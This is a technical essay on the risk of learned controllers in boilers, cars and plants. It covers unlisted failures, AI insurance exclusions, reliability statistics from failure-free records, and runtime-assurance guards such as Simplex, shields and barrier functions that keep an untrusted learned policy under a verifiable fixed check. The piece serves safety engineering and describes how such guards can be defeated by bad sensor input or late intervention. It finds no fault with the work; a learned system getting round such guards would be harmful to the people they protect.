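Engineers can usually trace a listed failure quickly. If a boiler fires past its limit, an inspector can check for a jumper wire, a blocked siphon or welded contacts. An unlisted failure may take weeks to trace, and in the meantime the owner has to decide whether to keep the other copies running. The Therac-25 in Tyler overdosed a second patient while the cause of the first overdose was still unknown. A full calculation should therefore include either the repeat failures likely before anyone finds the cause or the cost of shutting down the other copies.

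Once engineers know the cause of a failure, a fix is easier to distribute in software than in hardware. Someone has to visit 1,000 boilers to turn their misplaced siphons, but a vendor can send a corrected program to 1,000 controllers in an afternoon. Waymo's recalls show that such updates can be fast but don't always work.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for an unlisted failure. If someone left a jumper wire in place, that person and their employer are obvious candidates. If a learned policy misjudges a cold snap, the owner might blame the vendor, the vendor might blame the owner's sensors, and both might blame whoever supplied the training data. The dispute costs money and delays compensation. Companies have less reason to prevent a failure if they expect someone else to pay for it.

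The public may not blame anyone more for a rare disaster than for many small accidents. After Rheinberger's study, participants said that planners should answer for many small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance. If companies expected to escape blame this way, they would do too little to prevent joint failures.

### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurance works best when losses are independent and insurers know how often they occur. Suppose 10,000 boilers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100,000 claim in a given year. If they fail independently, the insurer pays about $1 million a year, and claims exceed $2 million in about one year in 600. If a single trigger with the same yearly chance makes them all fail together, the average is still $1 million, but the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion at once. Keeping that sum available would cost $30 million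 a year at 3%. Other insurers could share the risk and reduce this cost, but they too would need to know the odds. If the chance of a joint failure were 1 in 50 rather than 1 in 1,000, average claims would be $20 million a year.

Insurers began to limit their exposure to AI in late 2025. TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025) reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking US regulators for permission to restrict cover for claims involving chatbots and AI agents. They did so partly because they feared systemic, correlated losses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators it expected claims to increase, and that WR Berkley proposed excluding any claim that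 resulted from any use of AI. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to claims resulting from the use of a learned boiler controller.

Exclusions became more common in 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also applied for them, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of these requests. Standard wording that removes generative AI from general liability policies has been available since January, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, and no admitted (state-licensed) insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover.

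Many other insurance policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, thinks broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and wants a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

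The exclusions are some evidence that insurers find AI risks hard to price, but most of them concern generative AI rather than industrial control. AIG expects claims to become more frequent, but that could happen with listed failures too. An exclusion mainly shifts a loss from the insurer to the policyholder, though it increases the total harm if the loss bankrupts a small firm or injured people go uncompensated.

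Insurers may become more willing to offer cover as claims data accumulate. The injury claims that Swiss Re and Waymo compared are the kind of record an insurer needs to set a price. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should promote better risk management instead of excluding AI. Fire insurers could similarly charge less to insure boilers with a working cut-out.

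### What expected harm leaves out

Most of the reasons for treating an unforeseen failure as worse than a foreseen one can be included in a full calculation of expected harm. The table shows where each reason enters that calculation and what part of it, if any, the calculation leaves out.

| Reason | Where to count it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer preparations | Harm per failure | Nothing |
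| Operators out of practice | Harm per failure, cost of training | Nothing |
| Copies failing together | Harm from a joint failure, including delays | Dislike of concentrated harm in itself |
| Unknown failure rate | Average over the possible rates | Dislike of ambiguity in itself |
| Slow diagnosis | Repeat failures, lost service | Nothing |
| Unclear blame | Legal costs, weaker prevention | The unfairness of nobody answering for an injury |
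| Lack of insurance | Bankruptcies, unpaid victims | Nothing |
| Outcomes nobody has thought of | A rough allowance at best | Possibly most of the cost |

An analyst who has counted these costs should not add a general penalty for unpredictability, since that would count them twice. But a comparison that uses only failure rates omits nearly all of them.

Outcomes nobody has thought of are the hardest to include in an expected-harm calculation, because it needs a list of outcomes before it can give each one a probability. Stefánsson uses the term "conscious unawareness" for knowing that one may have overlooked an important outcome, and says there is no consensus on how to choose rationally then. A boiler owner can at least set an upper limit on the harm, since even the strangest policy can do little worse than leave the building cold or burst the boiler. Setting a limit would be much harder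 for the owner of an AI agent with access to email and bank accounts. Fixed mechanisms can have overlooked outcomes too, so only the difference between the old and new systems counts in favour of the premise.

A learned controller can also reduce the harm from failure when engineers know how the old mechanism fails but cannot prevent it or limit the damage. If preparations stopped none of the harm from device A, its expected harm would rise to 10 in 10,000, more than twice that of device B. In databases, for example, engineers have long known why ordinary estimators go wrong. Yet on the largest dataset that Wang and colleagues tested, PostgreSQL's worst error was still thousands of times larger than Naru's, even though Naru had the unlisted fault of giving different answers to the same query.

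## What testing and operating records can prove about rare failures

Analysts can count failures whatever their cause, even though they cannot assign a probability to an outcome nobody has thought of. If 1,000 boilers run a learned policy for many winters and almost none fail, the owner may not need a list of failure modes. The premise that neither testing nor guarding removes the problem of unlisted failures therefore depends partly on how much such a record can prove, which depends on how rare the failures have to be.

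### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a device fails on a fraction $p$ of demands, and each demand is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ demands without failing is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So it takes about $3/p$ trials without failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$. For a rate of one in 200, like that of the boiler's cut-out, this means 600 demands. "Confidence" has a narrow meaning here. A device that failed at rate $p$ or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. That is different from a 95% probability that the device is good, which also depends on how plausible a good device was before the test.

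The tester needs no list of failure modes, because any failure counts. But each failure makes the test longer. The same claim takes about $4.7/p$ trials with one failure and $6.3/p$ with two.

The rule also works for hours of continuous operation:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours | One copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
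| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is a real requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby derive it from the rule that a catastrophic failure condition should not be expected during the operating life of all airliners of one type, a total of 100 million to a billion flights.

### Attempts to shorten the test

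In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered several ways around these numbers, including fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program they examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last bug alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

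The gains from finding and fixing faults shrink because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. It also reports tests of a command and control system in which a nearly twelvefold increase in total testing time raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule that out only by running the program for a long time again.

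Another idea is to combine several versions of a program and let them vote. This works if the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can test for independence at such low failure rates. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal no joint failure. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict.

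Faster testing is more promising. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a minute would need 1,900 years of tests to reach their target if each test took a tenth of a second, but less than two years if each took a ten-thousandth of a second. In their 2011 newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But they say the main doubts are then whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and whether it can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

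### Road deaths

Driverless cars have a less demanding target than airliners. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

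Showing an improvement takes far longer. The second row of the table gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating it if the cars really are 20% better than human drivers.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

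*Automated Driving System Safety*, a 2020 paper, objects that the estimates in billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This has little effect here because the 275 million figure doesn't use that distribution, and a test of several billion miles would include dozens of deaths, enough for the normal approximation to be reasonable.

Fleets have grown since 2016. Regulators estimated in October 2025 that Waymo was driving two million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about 2.6 years and 11 billion would take more than a century. Driving records can therefore show whether such a fleet injures fewer people, and perhaps whether it kills more, but they can't show whether it kills slightly fewer.

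### What a clean record predicts

An owner may care less about confidence in a failure rate than about how long a good run will last. Littlewood and Strigini worked this out for an observer who begins with almost no idea of the failure rate $\lambda$ and treats all values as equally plausible. After a time $t_0$ without failure, low rates become more plausible than high ones, in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of surviving a further time $t$ is then

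$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. A boiler policy that has run for ten years without failing has an even chance of running another ten without failure, and a 1 in 11 chance of running another hundred.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. But a short test adds little to what the engineers already believed. In one of the paper's examples, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failure. Engineers could then give it an even chance of running for a million hours only if they had given it a 46% chance before the test.

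### Adding an argument about the design

If the record is too short, the remaining evidence has to come from an argument about the design. Such arguments rarely justify a precise probability for every possible failure rate. An engineer may be able to defend "I am 90% sure this program has no faults" without knowing how often it would fail if it did have one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* starts with a partial belief like this and uses whichever complete set of probabilities consistent with it gives the most pessimistic answer.

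If an engineer is 90% sure that a system has no faults, a failure-free run of any length gives at least a 92% chance that the system will run ten times as long again without failing, however often a faulty version would fail. For someone who started with almost no knowledge of the system, the chance was one in 11. Bloomfield and Rushby use this tenfold gain to explain how regulators can approve an airliner. Tests and design analysis justify flying a few aircraft in the first year, and that year's record then helps to justify flying more the next year. They report that Koopman accepts this method only when it starts from justified confidence in the design. Even then, the estimated risk is highest for the first passengers.

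A learned policy can't make full use of this, because nobody can plausibly argue that it has no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes this point about driverless cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a weaker belief, that the system has probably met a stated target.

For example, a boiler owner may have grounds to be 90% sure that a shutdown system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, but need only be 95% sure that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. The most pessimistic assumption consistent with this belief puts a 90% probability on a rate of exactly one in 100,000 and 10% on a rate just above one in 1,000, since a system that only just misses the requirement is the hardest to catch. After $n$ demands without failure, the probability that the system is good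 enough is

$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-n/100{,}000}}{0.9\,e^{-n/100{,}000} + 0.1\,e^{-n/1{,}000}}$$

The owner's confidence reaches 95% after about 755 demands, compared with 3,000 under the zero-failure rule. If the owner were only 10% sure at the start, reaching 95% would take about 5,200 demands.

Zhao and colleagues made the same calculation for road deaths. An assessor who is 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as they are. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. After one death, however, the assessor who began 90% sure needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles, while someone who began by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. A car as safe as the first assessor expected might almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence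 against that initial belief.

The savings are valid only if the initial 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can check by established methods. Much of the confidence would then come from components that are not learned.

The log also has to record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by failing to brake. If the log doesn't distinguish these failures, an assessor who is trying to be cautious can still be much too optimistic. In one case, an assessor who took the types into account needed about 1,000 times more failure-free decisions to regain the confidence lost after a single failure than one who didn't. In another,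 no number of failure-free decisions was enough. The assessor's evidence had left open the possibility that a good monitor never made one type of error, so an error of that type could rule out the monitor being good.

### Estimating failures of kinds not yet seen

A log that does contain failures can help to estimate $u$, the share of failures missing from the list. Suppose engineers sort 200 logged failures by kind and find that 30 are the only example of their kind. They could take each failure out of the log in turn and ask whether its kind appears among the other 199. The answer would be no for those 30, so the next failure has about a

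$$\frac{30}{200} = 15\%$$

chance of being of a new kind. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed this method, now called *Good–Turing estimation*, and Good published it in 1953. It requires no guess at how many unseen kinds there are.

The method assumes that failures are independent and that the mix of kinds of failure stays the same. Seven cars that enter the same closed lanes on one day are closer to one independent failure than to seven, and retraining a policy changes the mix. The estimate's margin of error would also be about seven percentage points either way if ten other kinds appeared exactly twice.

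The result depends heavily on how engineers define a kind of failure. They may soon have seen every kind if they sort the boiler policy's failures by effect, whereas sorting by exact trigger will make nearly every failure a new kind. Like an entry on the list of failure modes, a kind should be specific enough to help someone design a test or a repair.

In the hypothetical boiler fleet with $k$ at 4, the learned policy's yearly cost would fall from 12.5 to 7.25 if 15% of its failures were unlisted rather than half, putting it below the fixed controls' cost of 10. But a fleet with five failures a year would take 40 years to log 200. The method is better suited to frequent minor incidents in a large fleet, and those may not resemble the rare serious ones.

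### When the record stops applying

All these methods assume that the future will resemble the record. For a learned policy, the most obvious threat to that assumption is an update. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows tests to support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Zhao and colleagues let an assessor carry over part of the old record. After 69 million miles without a death, an assessor who is 99% sure that a new version is no worse needs another 19 million. One who is only 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than twice what the original version needed.

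At two million miles a week, even 19 million miles takes more than nine weeks. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) points out that updates may arrive every week and that each could invalidate earlier experience. Changes in the surroundings could also invalidate it, for example if a city redesigns its junctions or other drivers learn that a robotaxi always gives way.

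A large fleet may also have operated in less varied conditions than its total operating time suggests. A thousand boilers that run for three years have 3,000 boiler-years of operation, but if they are all in one city, they have been through only three winters. If failures are independent, a clean record shows that each boiler fails less than once in 1,000 years. If the danger is a kind of winter that makes them all fail together, the same record shows only that fewer than 63% of winters are of that kind.

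Salako and Muhammad examined an assessor who doubts that successive results are independent. As the failure-free run grew, the assessor's confidence in the monitor rose at first but eventually fell towards zero. An extremely long run of successes can be a sign that conditions have stayed easy, in which case it is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in harder ones.

Records can also miss most of the harm when disasters are rare. Suppose a plant has 100 small failures a year, each causing 1 unit of harm, and a 1% chance each year of a disaster causing 20,000 units. Disasters account for two thirds of the expected yearly harm of 300 units, yet there is a 90% chance that a ten-year record will contain none, and an analyst who relied on such a record would estimate the yearly harm at 100 units.

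### Near misses and simulated rare cases

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. If there is one accident for every 100 near misses, a fleet's operator could show that accidents happen less than once in 10 million hours by showing that near misses happen less than once in 100,000 hours. That takes 300,000 hours without a near miss, instead of 30 million without an accident. The method depends on knowing the ratio, which engineers can measure for familiar incidents, but a new kind of failure may cause an accident without any near misses first.

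Near misses are more dependable as a reason to make repairs. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. But a near miss only leads to repairs if someone recognises it as a warning. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew overcame the MCAS fault, but the aircraft took off again with the fault still present.

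Simulation can save even more time by concentrating on dangerous situations. If a child runs out from behind a parked van once in a million miles, a simulator can create that situation in every run. After 30,000 runs without a collision, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the car hits the child less than once in 10,000 such encounters, or once in 10 billion miles. It would take 30 billion miles of ordinary driving to show the same thing. *Importance sampling* extends this by making many rare conditions more common in the simulator and giving each result less weight to compensate.

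The calculation depends on knowing how often children run into the road and on simulating this realistically. Cheng (2021), in *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, tested models that use recorded traffic to estimate how uncertain a driver's next movements are. Widely used models of this kind can be highly inaccurate for rare events, which matter most in a safety test.

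There may also be too many situations to simulate. John Rushby, on a page for the research institute SRI, repeats a second-hand figure that 26 scenarios covered half of pedestrian accidents and the other half required 5,287. Importance sampling can make a listed scenario a million times more common, but it can't produce one that is impossible in the simulator. Waymo could have simulated thousands of school buses and still missed the fault if the simulated cars never classified themselves as blocking the bus.

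### Failure rates that records can support

Littlewood and Strigini, in their later article, reject a single numerical limit for all systems because the amount of available evidence varies too much. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Still, the calculations suggest rough limits.

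For failure rates down to about one in 1,000 demands or hours, a testing or operating record can be enough evidence by itself. An owner can collect 3,000 realistic trials of one boiler controller in a reasonable time, without knowing how it works. But Bloomfield and Rushby stress that testers must draw the trials at random from an accurate picture of real use, not simply run the system "randomly".

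For failure rates between one in 1,000 hours and one in 10 million hours, an operating record can be enough evidence only if many copies of the system run unchanged in varied conditions. Road deaths with human drivers fall in this range, at about one every four million hours at 25 mph. A large robotaxi fleet could log enough hours within a few years to support a claim that it matches that rate, but frequent updates would undermine the claim unless engineers could also argue that each new version was no worse than the last.

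For rarer failures, engineers need an argument about the design. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the standard for safety functions, highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Testing can therefore largely solve the problem of unlisted failures when those failures are frequent and mild. Owners can measure their total rate, add new kinds to the list as they appear, and accept the few that remain. When failures must be extremely rare because each would be a disaster, testing is not enough, and the owner of a learned policy needs some reason besides its record to believe that the worst outcomes won't happen. A network's parameters rarely provide one.

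## Keeping a fixed guard around a learned controller

A simpler component beside the network may provide a reason to trust the system when the network's parameters can't. If a fixed guard blocks every action that could lead to disaster, nobody has to list the ways the learned policy might go wrong. The owner keeps the policy's better average performance and relies on the guard for the worst cases. This can work very well, but only if the guard acts early enough and can measure the danger without relying on the learned policy.

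### The Simplex design

Lui Sha set out the best-known version of this idea in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha (2008) explains it with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they can't verify. They run the fast one first, but allow it only to rearrange the items, so it can't add, change or lose any. A short verified program then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items.

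For 1,000 items, the slow method takes about 500,000 comparisons, a good fast one takes about 10,000, and the check takes 999. The check adds about 10% to the fast program's comparisons, and the final answer is right whatever mistakes that program makes.

Controllers are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is the correct one. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead. Applied to a learned controller, his design, called Simplex, works as follows:

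1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The guard uses a model of the machine to predict the state that would result.
3. If a simple, verified fallback controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the guard lets the command through, even though it may be a poor one.
4. Otherwise, the guard rejects the command and the fallback takes over.
5. Once the machine is well within its limits again, the guard may let the learned controller resume.

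Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. Engineers designed both controllers by hand, so the method doesn't depend on how the complex controller is built.

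Engineers have to verify that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt the guard or the fallback, and that the fallback runs in time and works correctly. They can do this without understanding the complex controller. Sha even counts a hospital patient as an unverifiable component, because a patient who can press a button for more morphine may press it too often, and the pump still has to be safe.

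### Why the edge of the safe set is too late

The *safe set* contains every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet, such as every position in which a car is not touching anything. The *recoverable set* is smaller, because it contains only states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe from then on. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, define it exactly. If $B$ is the set of unsafe states, and $f(x, \text{fallback})$ is the state one step after $x$ with the fallback in charge, then a set $R$ is recoverable if

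$$R \cap B = \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad f(x, \text{fallback}) \in R \ \text{ for every } x \in R$$

Miller and colleagues use a small example to show that a guard can fail if it lets the learned controller act whenever the next state is safe. A machine has three states, which we can call the start, the corridor and the crash. The fallback controller would keep it at the start forever. The learned controller moves it into the corridor, and from there both controllers lead to the crash. The guard allows the move because the corridor itself is safe, and after that it can't prevent the crash. A guard that looked two steps ahead would prevent this crash, but it would fail if the corridor were longer.

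A guard that allows only moves into the recoverable set $R$ doesn't have this problem. Suppose the machine starts in $R$. If the learned controller's command would take it outside $R$, the guard replaces that command with the fallback's, which keeps the machine in $R$. The machine therefore never leaves $R$ and never reaches an unsafe state.

This proof assumes nothing about the learned controller, so it holds even if the controller chooses commands at random or fails in a way that nobody has listed. It does assume that the guard's model of the machine is right and that the sensors measure the machine's state correctly.

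Such a guard can also be too cautious. In a second example, the learned controller would step back from the corridor to the start, while the fallback would still crash in the corridor. Moving back and forth between the start and the corridor is safe, but the guard never allows the first step, so the learned controller never acts. Miller and colleagues treat this as wasted performance, though an owner who installed the guard because nobody could vouch for the learned controller might reasonably accept the loss.

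They propose training the guard's switching rule by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for unsafe states so large that the best-scoring rule must be safe if any safe rule exists. They compared it with a standard guard that calculates which states the untrusted controller could reach. The table gives the average share of the time for which each guard left the untrusted controller in charge, over 100 random simulated trials. (The untrusted controllers were hand-written.)

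| Scenario | Standard guard | Trained guard |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Vehicle following a leader | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft following a leader past obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four vehicles following a leader | 53.8% | 46.8% |

Neither guard broke the safety limit in these trials, although the standard one did in a separate cruise-control test. A hundred trials without a violation rule out only failure rates above about 3%. The proof covers only the best possible switching rule, which training may not find. The trained guard is also a learned policy, so it brings back the problem that a fixed guard is supposed to solve.

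### A car approaching a stationary obstacle

Suppose a learned policy drives a car at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle. The guard can brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take half a second to respond. The distance it needs is

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 + 40 = 50 \text{ m}$$

The car stays in the safe set until it touches the obstacle, but it leaves the recoverable set 50 m away. If the guard acts at 45 m, the car still hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, and if it acts at 30 m, the car hits at about 14 m/s. A guard that checks the distance ten times a second should act at 52 m, because the car may cross the 50 m line just after a check.

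The stopping distance depends heavily on tyre grip. If a wet road allows braking at only 4 m/s², the car needs 60 m to stop, and if snow allows only 2 m/s², it needs 110 m. A guard that can't measure grip must either brake at 110 m even when the road is dry or fail to stop in time on snow.

The guard also depends on the obstacle being detected. Suppose it gets its distances from the car's trained perception system, which has missed the obstacle and lists nothing closer than a truck 200 m away. Since 200 m is more than 50 m, the guard does not intervene, and the car hits the obstacle at 20 m/s. The guard's formula was correct and its software worked as specified, but the distance it received was wrong.

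Partial detection can be just as bad. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to the timeline that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, enough time for a car at 20 m/s to travel 112 m. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "unknown", and it never determined where she was heading.

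### Shields and barrier functions

Engineers can build a guard in several other ways, most of which differ in when the guard intervenes or how much it has to calculate in advance. A *shield* blocks particular actions. For a machine with a limited number of states, a program can work out which actions in each state leave at least one safe way to continue, and the shield blocks the rest.

A *control barrier function* allows gentler corrections. Engineers choose a function $b(x)$ that is zero or more throughout the set where they want the machine to stay, and limit how fast it may fall. A simple version of the rule is

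$$b(x_{k+1}) - b(x_k) \ge -\alpha\, b(x_k), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

For the car, $b$ could be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, $b$ is 10. If $\alpha$ is one fifth, the next step must leave $b$ at 8 or more. If the learned policy's command would leave it at 5, the guard substitutes the closest command that leaves it at 8. The car then starts slowing before it has to brake hard.

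*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods. One computes the largest possible safe region on a grid, but the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. A barrier function takes less computing, but it usually covers only part of that region and can be hard to find for a complicated machine. A *predictive safety filter* searches at each step for a complete backup plan that ends somewhere known to be safe. This avoids computing the region in advance but takes more computing while the machine is running.

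A guard can sometimes help a controller learn. In one example, a controller learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. When a barrier function kept the cart within set limits during training, the controller reached high scores after fewer attempts than without it.

Some guards limit only the average rate of bad actions. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) restrains a new policy by using an old one that people already consider safe. The guard rejects enough of the new policy's proposals that no action is more than, say, about five times as likely as it was under the old policy. Records from the old policy determine how high this cap can be while keeping the expected rate of bad actions below a limit the user has chosen. This suits a laboratory that can tolerate wasting one protein design in 20, but not a boiler, where one bad action could cause an explosion.

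### Assuring the guard or the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on systems with learned components. Under the *dependability* perspective, which they favour, engineers trust those components as little as possible and guard them with simpler ones. A guard may contain some AI, but the outermost guard should be conventional software that engineers can verify. Under the *trustworthiness* perspective, engineers try to assure the learned component itself, through careful training, built-in limits and automated checks.

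Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, object that as more of a system consists of AI, engineers tend to shift from using AI safely to trying to make the AI safe. They think this shift is a mistake, because nobody understands a large network well enough to argue that it has few faults. The proofs about the small collision-avoidance networks could be cited in favour of trying to make the AI trustworthy, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that methods for proving a network robust haven't scaled up to something like a driverless car's object detector. Even a robust detector, whose answers don't change when the image changes slightly, may be consistently wrong.

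A design can also combine the two perspectives, as in the proposal to keep part of the collision-avoidance table for use where the network fails a check. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a driverless car needs both, because a guard can hardly perceive other road users well without AI.

They contrast this with a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can measure the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, so the guard doesn't depend on any learned component. Engineers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on a closed track doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

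One option on ordinary roads is an emergency brake that uses conventional software to detect obstacles ahead. Engineers can verify it, but it covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted crashes into 37 categories, many of which don't involve hitting something straight ahead. The brake may also activate too often or too hard for passengers to accept.

They therefore suggest adding a layer between the controller and its guard, as in nuclear plants, where operating controls run the plant efficiently, a limitation system corrects it if it deviates from normal operation, and a shutdown system acts only if both fail. In a car, the main system might correctly identify a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car hard. A middle system that also detected an unknown object could change lanes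 early, so the brake would not have to act.

The middle system needs its own perception, or it will miss the same pedestrians as the main one. Even then, nobody can show that the two fail independently. Go programs from different teams lost to the same ring attack, which is a reason not to assume independence. Bloomfield and Rushby require the middle layer only to reduce how often the last layer has to act. The last layer is therefore still responsible for safety, but a brake that responds only to obstacles ahead won't protect a cyclist beside the car.

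### A learned policy in a chemical plant

Process plants avoid most of the perception problem, because software can read a pressure gauge or a level sensor without a trained network. They also usually have a safe state, since operators can stop the process. When a learned policy takes over the adjustments, the separate shutdown system usually stays in place.

The best-documented example is a distillation column at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Engineers trained the column's control policy on a simulator built from plant data. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and entered the settings they accepted. The policy later controlled the valves by itself for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Control Global reports that no operator had to take over and no product was out of specification.

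Yokogawa reported that by the time the policy was formally adopted in 2023, it had also handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C. In 2026, ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura said the model had caused no problems in more than four years of use.

The plant kept its alarms and interlocks, fixed rules limit what the policy can do, and operators can return to conventional control at any time. Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* gave these safeguards as one reason for not worrying. Some operators were still nervous, and during the 35 days they telephoned to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. None of those moves seems to have done any harm.

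The 40% saving in steam is relative to people adjusting the valves by hand, so it doesn't show that a learned policy beats a fixed mechanism, although the staff say they had tried and failed to automate the valves by conventional means. All these accounts come from the supplier, its customer or coverage that the supplier sponsored.

The safety record is also hard to interpret. None of the accounts includes how often the fixed limits or interlocks overrode the policy, so the guard may account for much of the good record or almost none of it. By the zero-failure rule, four years without a problem shows with 95% confidence only that problems occur less than once every 16 months or so on average.

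Even that assumes the policy stayed the same. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but it also describes a new version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. These may have been different shutdowns. If they were the same, the 35-day trial tested a different version from the one that followed.

### Cooling data centres

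Google's data centres are a second example. In 2016, Google's AI company DeepMind reported that a learned system had cut the energy used for cooling by 40% when staff followed its recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controlled the cooling directly. It saved about 12% at launch and about 30% after nine months, compared with the period before AI control. This comparison is closer than the first example's to the one an owner of fixed controls needs.

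Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the best ones that met its constraints. It discarded actions with low-confidence predictions. Software checked each remaining action against a list of safety limits written by the data centre's operators, and the local control system checked it again before carrying it out. If operators switched the system off, the ordinary rules took over again.

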